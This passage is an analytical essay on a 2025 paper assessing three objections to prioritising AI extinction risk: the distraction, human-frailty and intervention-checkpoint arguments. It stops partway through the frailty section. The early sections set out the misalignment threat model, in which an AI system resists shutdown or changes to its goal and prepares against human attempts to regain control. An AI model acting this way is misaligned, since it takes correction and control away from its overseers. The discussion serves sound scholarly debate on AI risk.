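# Three arguments against prioritising AI existential risk: distraction, human frailty and checkpoints for intervention

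## The extinction warning and the three objections to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, though the public argument is almost entirely about extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the worry reached a much wider public in the spring of 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence warning about extinction.

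The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of publication. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the 2018 Turing Award winners, headed the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three companies that build the most capable systems, also signed. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

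The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed the statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* added that Yann LeCun, the third of the 2018 Turing Award winners and then at Meta, had not signed either, so the field's most decorated researchers disagreed from the start. The signatories included both people who sell AI and people with nothing obvious to gain from alarm about it, which matters because one of the objections concerns the sellers' motives.

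The sentence is also weaker than its reputation suggests. It gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how extinction would happen, and proposes no policy. The organisers wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. Their press release said that the harms people already suffer from AI must be addressed as well. *The Problem*, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long held the darkest view, quotes the same sentence but goes much further. MIRI's staff expect an unprecedented catastrophe if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone can sign the 2023 statement and reject that forecast, so an objection that refutes MIRI's view may not refute the statement.

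### Two routes to catastrophe

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the scenarios in the literature for how AI could cause extinction into two routes. The paper, by seven researchers who are mostly philosophers at European universities, is also the fullest attempt so far to put the objections into strict logical form.

One way AI could cause an existential catastrophe is through accident or misuse, which wouldn't require a system more intelligent than its users. Weapons of mass destruction are the main concern. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to design chemical weapons instead. It generated thousands of candidates, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. Swoboda and colleagues fear that similar methods could yield pathogens that spread more easily and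 resist treatment. They add that language models could enable more people to attempt this by supplying expert knowledge step by step, while made-to-order genes keep getting cheaper.

The other route is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. The literature on misalignment usually assumes a system far more capable than today's, often a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The argument relies heavily on this definition because it covers planning, persuasion and deception as much as mathematics.

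The reasoning begins with the difficulty of saying precisely what one wants. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat. A developer may likewise give a powerful system a goal that doesn't match what the developer wants.

The gap matters more because pursuing most goals could cause harm. Some intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal. A system must keep running to reach its goal, so continued operation is useful to it. More computing power, more money and better reasoning also help. So does protecting the present goal from alteration, since a system with a new goal will not achieve the old one. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is about which aims are useful, and it does not depend on the machine feeling malice or fear of death.

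In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own design could start a cycle in which each improvement made the next one easier, until the machine far exceeded human intelligence. If the cycle ran quickly, people would have little time to find a mistake in the goal they had set.

If people deploy the system, notice that it is doing something they did not want, and try to switch it off or change its goal, the system has reason to resist, because either move would threaten the intermediate aims just described. If it is superintelligent by then, it can foresee the attempt and prepare for it, and people probably will not regain control.

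That account assumes that superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, a claim Katja Grace puts first in her outline of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She lists reasons to expect this: goal-directed systems are worth money, training may produce them unintentionally, and some theoretical results suggest that a system with a little goal-directedness will tend to acquire more. The claim matters because a system that answers questions without pursuing any goal has nothing to protect, so the Midas problem would do far less damage.

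Speed, on the other hand, does not seem necessary to the argument. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version without an intelligence explosion, in which people build competent agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and end up in a future that the agents mostly control. Rapid growth in capability makes the danger worse by shortening the time for correction, but people could also lose control slowly.

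Suppose, for illustration, that a chain like this has five steps, and someone gives each an 80% chance if the earlier steps hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. That person can think every step likely and the conclusion unlikely, and may still find a one-in-three chance of extinction intolerable.

Nobody has settled how likely the steps are. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, describe the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested. A Lawfare review of the recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known pessimists, called its central thesis unproven. *AI Survival Stories* (2025) offers a way to locate disagreements about the warning. It reduces the warning to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity, and uses them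 to classify the ways humanity might survive. People who expect progress to stall reject the first premise, and those who expect powerful systems to remain under control reject the second.

### The objections

Many critics in the press do neither of these things, or do them only in passing. They reply in one of three ways.

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Several supporters, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, add that this talk suits people who have invested in AI companies.

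According to the human frailty argument, AI is dangerous because the people who design, use and regulate it are ignorant, hasty, selfish or badly coordinated. Society has good reason to work on those failings anyway, so it need not spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The checkpoints-for-intervention argument holds that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed a series of points at which they could have stopped, from building it to giving it access to weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarised the argument as "don't build one."

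### What Swoboda and colleagues did

These replies appear mostly in interviews, opinion pieces, blog posts and social media. Swoboda and colleagues noticed that Bostrom and others had defended the warning at book length, while scholarly work against it was scarce, with a few exceptions such as a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. So they collected press statements, grouped them into the three arguments above, and wrote each out as numbered premises leading to a conclusion. They then assessed whether each argument was valid and sound.

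In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Consider the argument "All mushrooms are safe to eat; the death cap is a mushroom; so the death cap is safe to eat." This is valid but unsound, because death caps can kill and the first premise is therefore false. A second argument is "Some mushrooms are poisonous; the death cap is a mushroom; so the death cap is poisonous." Every line is true, but the argument is invalid because "some" leaves open whether the death cap is one of the poisonous mushrooms.

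The second mushroom argument also shows that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues judge that none of the three objections gives a compelling reason to discount or deprioritise existential risk from AI. Even if they are right about every premise, the warning might still distract some people, and people might still be able to stop a dangerous system in time. Someone might reach these conclusions through better arguments.

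They also say that they care less about fidelity to any particular critic than about a clear and plausible line of thought. They do not attribute the premises to the people they quote, or claim that these are the only objections. This is reasonable, since newspaper interviews rarely contain complete arguments. But whoever reconstructs an opponent's argument chooses its premises, and an overly strong premise is easy to refute. Gebru or Pinker could fairly answer that they never held the premise that fails. A reader should therefore check whether a small change would save each objection before rejecting it.

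One of the seven, Risto Uuk, has a professional stake in the outcome. He is Head of European Policy and Research at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that campaigns on this danger. The institute's profile *Risto Uuk* credits him with helping to shape the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. In 2025 the institute organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among those behind the call, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and by June 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatures. Uuk (2025) announced on Bluesky that he is also writing a book on AI safety with Lode Lauwaert, another of the seven.

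Uuk's affiliation, which the paper lists on its front page, should count very little against the paper's reasoning, since any reader can check whether a conclusion follows. It should count for more where the authors had to exercise judgement, above all in choosing which facts to set against the critics. Readers should want evidence from elsewhere on those points. The paper also uses the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development as an example in its discussion of checkpoints.

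The paper has since passed peer review. Swoboda and colleagues published it in *Ethics and Information Technology* on 25 November 2025, and it appeared in the journal's March 2026 issue. The journal version has the same author list and abstract as the preprint, so its aims and three arguments are also the same.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

In April 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that concentrating on it "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Swoboda and colleagues quote the passage as an example of the critics' case. Her remarks contain at least two separate claims, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion in this debate.

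The extinction warning raises three separate questions. The first is how likely AI is to cause extinction. The second is whether that risk deserves priority now, given limited money and attention. The third is whether talking about it does harm through its effects on voters, investors and governments.

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eighty million expected deaths, so someone who thinks the catastrophe very unlikely may still want to make it a high priority. Someone else may think the danger is real but distant, and that nothing done today would help. A third person could rank the risk first and still regret the publicity. The editors of *Nature* worried in 2023 that the doomsday story spurs countries to race to build the technology, and that worry would be, if anything, more serious for someone who believed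 the story.

The distraction argument concerns the effects of talking about extinction risk. Even if it is entirely sound, it doesn't show how likely extinction is, because a true warning can distract people just as a false one can. To draw a conclusion about priority, a critic needs a further premise, such as that the attention the warning drew would have done more good elsewhere.

Supporters of the human frailty argument say that work on ordinary human failings would deal with any existential risk from superintelligent AI, so separate work on AI takeover adds little. The argument is about priority and, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, leaves open whether the risk exists.

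Of the three objections, the checkpoints argument comes closest to addressing whether the risk is real. Its supporters grant, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence might exist one day and might have goals opposed to ours, but they deny that disaster must follow, because humanity will have several chances to intervene. The size of the risk also depends on whether people would use those chances, and someone could accept the argument and still expect humanity to miss them all.

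## The distraction argument

Many of the best-known statements of the distraction argument date from the spring and summer of 2023, each responding to a particular piece of news. Soon after Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned readers not to mistake science fiction for science and asked them to focus on the problems AI causes today. In June, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

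The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that Price and Connelly (2023) quoted in *Nature and the Machines* to attack it. The editors also feared an arms race. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argues that the doomsday story attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of the risks and how to address them.

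Timnit Gebru made a more personal charge the same month, calling the extinction story a diversion tactic used by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. She doubted the credibility of anyone who could switch from praising the technology's promise to warning of its dangers. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell's complaint in *El País* about lost focus was similar. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, extended the accusation to politicians in his 2024 blog essay "Harms (Part 1: Distraction)". He argued that companies use talk of extinction to look safety-minded while their products do damage, and that political leaders use it to cover their failure to deal with that damage.

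*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Montreal researchers and a Google vice president), offers an explanation of why focusing on one danger from AI would take attention away from another. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose. Public attention is also limited, and it tends to concentrate on the same issues because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. The essay accepts some research on extinction, but objects to making it a "global priority", the phrase in the 2023 statement, which the essay interprets as one of society's highest priorities.

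The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a milder version of the argument in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepts that long-term risks are serious but complains of "outsized attention" to superintelligence when existing models already need governing.

The argument became prominent again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. A writer in the British magazine Prospect complained that interviewers had let the industry set the terms of debate by treating people inside it as the natural authorities on its dangers. The article quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks that people who build regulations around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies.

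The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* applies the argument to war. Its writer argues that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what it is told. The main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. But the writer also concedes that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering, and wants governments to nationalise AI companies and build an international non-proliferation system, which someone mainly worried about extinction might also support.

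The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, think warnings of imminent danger from AI are sincere but mistaken, and bad for AI safety. They agree that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes, including pandemics. But they object that the dramatic warnings get the coverage while better-grounded dangers, such as cascading failures of computer networks, get little. In their version of the distraction argument, the neglected risk is also large-scale and may also lie in the future.

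### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues turn the earlier statements into two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it; (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and (d) politicians aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
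2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk from AI distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

The argument has the form "P; if P then Q; therefore Q", so it is valid, and a critic has to find a false premise. Premise 1 is easier to attack than it needs to be, because it asserts all four effects together. If a supporter were right about executives, companies and politicians but wrong about investment, the argument would be unsound. The supporter can avoid this by claiming instead that the talk has at least one of the four effects, and that any one of them is enough to distract. This version is still valid. Its first premise is easier to defend, but its second is harder, because it now requires each effect to be enough on its own.

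Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the effect does not support the argument.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But the authors find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. More investment also doesn't have to mean less work on present harms, since some of the money could pay for that work. The common-cause explanation is persuasive, but the *Nature* editors' complaint about a race is only partly about distraction, because a race could make present harms worse even if people paid them just as much attention.

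The authors point out that executives were far from the only people to sign the 2023 statement. Wealthy businesses have long dominated policy discussion, and tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down risks. Executives who lobby for self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but they would do so anyway, and the prospect of extinction, if anything, strengthens the case for oversight. This shows that executives can dominate without talking about extinction, but not that such talk gives them no extra help. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists say they think technology leaders are monopolising the discussion by conveying that the risks exceed human comprehension. If a danger is supposed to be that hard to understand, journalists will naturally turn to the people who built the technology.

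The case against the claim about company framing is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Neither example is strong evidence, because a company will apologise for a public embarrassment whatever it tells legislators about the future, and it can silence its staff on safety while its chief executive gives speeches about superintelligence. Whether the framing has the claimed effect remains unproven.

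As evidence against the claim in legislation, the paper cites decisions by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in September 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. The signed bills are better evidence than the veto, because they show that the same legislature found time for present harms. By the time Newsom vetoed the catastrophic risk bill, legislators had already spent part of their session on it.

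The authors conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", while allowing that extinction talk could cause some distraction. That seems fair for the argument as they wrote it, but their version leaves out the best part of the case, which is that attention is finite. They use the *Noema* essay for the checkpoints argument, and none of their four effects involves limited attention. They address the idea only when they assess premise 2, where they reply that attention and resources are not always zero-sum.

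A supporter could drop the four effects and argue from finite capacity instead. The institutions that deal with AI can handle only so much in a given period, and making extinction a priority uses some of that capacity. At least some of what it uses would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms, so they get less than they would have. This version doesn't depend on claims about hype or executives. Almost all of the doubt is about whether any of that capacity would otherwise have gone to present harms.

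### Which resource is in short supply?

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, shows how the third step can fail. Häggström is a mathematician who works on both present and future risks but says his heart is on the safety side. He considers two neighbouring fields, AI safety, which he identifies with existential risk, and AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms. If the two together get a fixed amount of attention, whatever AI safety gains, AI ethics loses. But alarm about AI safety may persuade people that the combined field matters, so that it grows and some of the growth spills over to AI ethics.

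Suppose AI gets 100 units of attention, 20 for extinction risk and 80 for present harms, and talk of extinction then doubles the 20 to 40. Attention to present harms falls to 60 if the total stays at 100, but rises to 90 if the total grows to 130. Present harms get more attention whenever total attention to AI grows by more than attention to extinction risk does.

Even with attention to present harms at 90, there could have been some crowding out, meaning that these harms got less attention than they otherwise would have. Attention to them would probably have risen after ChatGPT anyway. If it would have reached 110 without the extinction talk, then the talk reduced it by 20 units, even though the figures showed growth. Swoboda and colleagues base their verdict partly on signs that attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown. Those signs are evidence against a collapse in attention,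 but not against crowding out. Häggström treats the direction of the effect as an empirical question, one that survey experiments and funding records can help to answer.

The answer may also depend on the resource, because some, such as public concern, can expand more easily than others. Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They are surely right about worry, since people can start worrying about extinction while still worrying about biased mortgage decisions. Their reply is much weaker against the claim about legislatures, which can debate only one bill at a time.

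Press coverage is harder to expand than concern, because a news programme has a fixed length and an interviewer gets only a handful of questions. But a segment on extinction might replace one on house prices rather than one on facial recognition, in which case present harms from AI would get no less coverage.

The finite-attention claim is most convincing when applied to lawmaking. Blake Richards thinks that politicians who hear a long list of AI risks in a meeting will remember only a few, and that extinction will be one of them, displacing a risk they could have remembered instead, such as biased models in mortgage decisions. The *Noema* essay also describes conflicts between rules, which could arise even if legislators had unlimited time. Limits on the open release of AI models might make sense if the aim is to stop a system escaping human control, but Richards and colleagues fear that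 they would get in the way of rules meant to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies.

One version of the distraction argument is that AI safety diverts money from other causes. On an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025, Thorstad said that movements such as effective altruism, which tries to do the most good per dollar, had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, towards AI safety and away from work such as saving lives at about $5,000 each. That money would mostly have bought things like malaria nets, not audits of biased algorithms, so its loss supports a conclusion about global poverty but has little bearing on present harms from AI.

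The amounts are also open to doubt. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, calculated that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024, and that the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, still gave about twice as much to global health. On his count, even "hundreds of millions" is generous. Private investment in AI that year was about $150 billion, more than 800 times the safety figure, so critics who want to redirect money towards present harms have a far larger source to consider.

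Thorstad's point about research effort is closer to the original complaint. He says that people worried about extinction have taken over the term "AI safety", which ought to also cover militarisation and the theft of information by foreign governments. A funder who sets aside money for "safety" may then believe those problems are taken care of. Richards and colleagues give a smaller example, in which researchers who must fill in questionnaires about how their work might affect existential risk could have less time to ask whether it is reproducible or reinforces social biases. But some research helps with both kinds of problem. Richards and colleagues also recommend work on detecting manipulation by AI systems, which would be useful even with systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

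### Effects and motives

Gebru's charge and Thorstad's essay each combine a claim about the effects of talking about extinction with a claim about people's motives for doing so. These claims need different evidence, and neither implies the other. A sincere warning can take up legislators' time as easily as a cynical one, and a company that tries to distract people might fail. Richards and colleagues think most researchers who raise the alarm sincerely want to reduce risk but haven't considered the side effects.

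The best-known claim about motives is that companies seek regulatory capture, shaping regulation so that it serves them instead of restraining them. The Nation quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics suspect that frightened politicians will pass rules that established firms can meet and newcomers can't, such as expensive tests before release, giving a few companies permanent control of the market. In the same article, Richard Seymour, a writer on the radical left, instead sees the inflated threat as hype that makes the technology sound powerful, by giving it a will of its own, and hides the human purposes built into it.

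Critics often combine these accusations, although they attribute different aims to AI companies. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation, while the executives in Swoboda and colleagues' first premise want to escape it by regulating themselves. Both descriptions could fit a company that wants mild rules it has helped to write, or they could fit different companies. But a firm's lobbying for strict, binding tests would be evidence for Sacks's accusation and against the one about self-regulation, so a critic can't count every instance of lobbying as support for both. The companies' lobbying records are the evidence to check. The capture charge also doesn't depend on present harms, since rules that kept competitors out would support it even if AI had never harmed anybody.

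Swoboda and colleagues doubt that deliberate distraction would be a clever strategy, since frightening the public about AI is likely to bring more regulation of current products. This is a good objection to the idea that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation, but it doesn't apply to Sacks's claim that companies want regulation.

Suspicion about motives matters most when an audience has to take somebody's word, such as when a company describes tests that outsiders can't repeat. It matters much less when an argument is printed in full. People on the safety side also question their opponents' motives. Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists dismiss extinction risk out of habit or because of their politics, though he labels this speculation. Like Gebru's suspicion, it does little to support the case being made.

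### From distraction to priority

The conclusion is about effects and leaves the size of the extinction risk open. But calling something a distraction implies a judgement that it deserves less attention than whatever it interrupted. A fire alarm that interrupts a lecture is not a distraction if the building is on fire. That judgement therefore depends partly on how likely and how bad the danger is.

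People can agree on how much attention extinction risk takes from present harms and still disagree about whether the shift does net damage, because they judge the risk differently. Suppose, for illustration, that of every four hours policymakers spend on extinction, they would otherwise have spent one on present harms and three on nothing of value. The shift then does net damage only if an hour on present harms is worth more than four on extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero will find that easy to believe, but someone who puts it at 10% probably won't.

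Häggström therefore calls the reality of the risk a core issue. If the risk is a ghost story, as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, there is a strong case for moving the resources elsewhere, but if it is real, trying to silence discussion of it is a mistake. He complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the danger rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. The complaint doesn't apply to the *Noema* essay, much of which argues that extinction is unlikely. The *Noema* essay also compares AI with asteroids, saying that society spends little on deflecting them because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. That is a reason to treat AI the same way only if extinction from AI is also improbable, so the comparison depends on the essay's arguments that it is.

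Some critics say a priority must be urgent as well as important. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) contrasts extinction from AI with the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change, which were already under way or close at hand. The article argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a strong challenge to a chief executive, but it is too strict as a test of priority, because a distant danger can need early work if the remedy takes a long time to develop. Häggström adds that "long-term" had become a misleading label by 2024, when many forecasts of the time until the critical breakthrough had fallen from decades to less than ten years.

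Price and Connelly have both led the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so they are writing about their own field. They argue that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and they suggest this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. They don't claim to show that AI exceeds the limit, but they object that *Nature*'s editors dismissed the risk without showing that it falls below it. That seems right as far as it goes, but exceeding such a low limit only shows that a risk deserves some attention. It doesn't show that the risk belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war, which was the point at issue in the *Noema* article.

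### The reverse charge

If attention is scarce, talk of bias and privacy should also be able to distract from extinction risk. Häggström expected each side to accuse the other of distraction. He found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, and that safety researchers hardly ever objected to the ethicists' actual work. Apart from an occasional snide remark, the closest he found to such an objection was Hinton's opinion that replacement by a smarter intelligence is a more serious threat than discrimination, and Hinton added that discrimination needs urgent attention.

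Hinton was blunter when CNN asked why he had not spoken up in 2020, after Google fired Gebru. He replied that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini criticised the remark in The Boston Globe in 2023, when they were research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. They wrote that talk of larger risks should not draw attention away from present ones, and traced both kinds of harm to companies with incentives to put their own interests first. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* that August, Brauner and Chan similarly argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

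Richards and colleagues write that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention alone can't justify this asymmetry, because time spent on bias is also time not spent on extinction. They suggest that tackling probable dangers may prevent the improbable one, which could support their claim, but they also say that some research on existential risk brings immediate benefits, so the overlap runs in both directions. Richards's point about politicians' memories gives them better grounds. If politicians always remember extinction but often forget biased mortgage decisions, existential risk would displace known harms more than the reverse, though this is a guess about how politicians behave and he offered no measurements.

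In September 2023 Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar discussed the essay with an interviewer from the AI safety side, who published an account of the conversation. The interviewer asked whether the same reasoning would mean neglecting future warming to focus on the damage climate change does now. They said no, because scientists understand emissions well and agree on the direction of the remedy, but experts disagree about whether pausing AI development would even help. Richards compared knowledge of AI risk to climate science in the 1970s, and said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble climate science at the turn of the millennium. He also said he would have supported the 2023 statement if it had said only that researchers need to consider extinction from AI. The three proposed that both camps ask politicians for audits of AI systems, for systems whose workings people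 can interpret, and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

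## The human frailty argument

Unlike supporters of the distraction argument, people who make the human frailty argument see little conflict between work on present harms and work on extinction risk. They think the same carelessness, greed and credulity that cause AI's present harms would also cause any later AI catastrophe, so correcting those failings addresses both.

Early versions of this argument appeared on 30 May 2023, the day of the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collects comments that ten researchers in Britain gave to journalists. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, saw no evidence of an existential threat and blamed most of the danger on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". He pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing,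 courts and job interviews. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, attributed the most severe risks to human shortsightedness. In her view, people spread convincing fakes, let AI take jobs without planning how to retrain workers, and may forget how to think critically. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thought people were much more likely to damage democracy by relying on AI that is "more stupid than smart" than to be wiped out by a system with human-level general intelligence.

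None of these harms requires a superintelligence. But the three did not agree about extinction. Liakata gave misuse the highest priority but said that society should also discuss and mitigate the risk of extinction.

The following March, five researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, gave their answers in *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). Edward Geist called AI an "amplifier for human stupidity". Benjamin Boudreaux feared a slow-moving catastrophe, like climate change, in which small harms weaken institutions and people's control over their own lives. Jeff Alstott worried that AI could give someone malicious the knowledge needed to bring back smallpox. Most of their concern was about people, but they disagreed about how much was at stake. According to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Boudreaux and Alstott thought AI threatened humanity's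 future, two others did not think the threat was irreversible, and Geist was unsure.

One of Geist's examples was a machine that does what its user asks for instead of what they should have asked for. This is the Midas problem, the starting point of the case for misalignment. Geist uses the word "stupidity" for the same mistake that writers on superintelligence call a technical difficulty.

### Kinds of frailty

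Swoboda and colleagues define human frailties as the limits that people have because of their typical attributes. Physical frailties are limits of speed, strength, perception and stamina. Mental frailties include ignorance, poor reasoning, bias and forgetfulness, and moral frailties include selfishness, recklessness and weakness of will. Collective frailties are the limits of organisations and communities.

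*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) treats AI as a technology comparable to electricity or the internet, and describes failures that illustrate several kinds of human frailty. High-frequency trading programs, which probably played a part in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, expose a physical limit because they act faster than any person can follow. In a mental failing, the developers of an early Bing chatbot apparently did not foresee that anyone would talk to it for more than a handful of turns, and it behaved erratically in long conversations. A criminal who uses a language model to write a phishing email shows a moral failing. Collective frailty appears when companies cut back on safety because each fears losing to a more reckless competitor, as American steamboat companies did in the nineteenth century.

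People can fail in these ways when they design, use or regulate a system. The company Epic designed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool therefore looked accurate in the company's own checks, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. New York City's government introduced a chatbot without adequate testing, and the chatbot told businesses to break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments were slow to regulate the algorithms that determine what people see on social media, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product.

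The classification matters because each failing needs a different remedy. Training can reduce ignorance but not greed, which a fine might deter. Neither training nor fines will enable people to react in a millisecond.

### From frailty to priority

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in five steps and a conclusion. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
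2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. Society has reason to invest in reducing those frailties whether or not AI poses an existential risk.
5. If steps 3 and 4 hold, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios involving superintelligence, AI takeover or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as versatile as a person.

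Conclusion: there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and the conclusion follows from the last three steps. The argument is therefore valid, so a critic must dispute at least one of its four premises.

Whether frailty is always necessary for disaster depends on what counts as frailty. If it means a recognisable fault such as recklessness or prejudice, Swoboda and colleagues have a counterexample in which several groups of researchers work independently, without doing anything wrong, but produce results that are dangerous in combination. AI systems might also make some of the advances, alone or with people, and then some of the decisions that led to disaster would not be due to human frailty.

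A supporter of the argument will say that these cases involve frailty too, because the researchers failed to coordinate, somebody combined their results without thinking hard enough, or somebody delegated too much to a machine. Swoboda and colleagues accept that these points have merit but think they make the argument trivial. Anyone who traces decisions back far enough will find an individual or collective failing behind every technological disaster, so the claim is true of AI only because it is true of every technology. Similarly, every road death involves some human limit, such as a driver's slow reactions or an engineer's poor junction design, but knowing this does not help a transport minister choose between seat belts and speed cameras.

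An intermediate definition is probably best. Frailty could mean a failing that competent people could have avoided with the knowledge of their time. The claim would then have some content, because some disasters would involve no frailty, but it would no longer be obviously true. A developer might follow the best practice of the day, under honest and well-informed regulators, and still build a system with the wrong goal because nobody yet knew how to specify the right one. Much of the literature on misalignment is about this possibility.

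Supporters could also give up "always" and claim only that frailty plays a part in the most likely catastrophes, which is all that Liakata and Véliz claimed. This weaker claim would be a good reason to spend most of the available money on reducing ordinary failings, but doing so would not reduce the rest of the risk, and somebody would still have to work on that.

### How far people can correct their failings

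Swoboda and colleagues do not challenge the step from "frailty is necessary" to "reducing frailty reduces the risk". Removing a necessary condition does prevent the result, but such a condition is a useful target only if people can change it enough. Gravity, for example, is necessary for falls, but people cannot prevent falls by reducing it.

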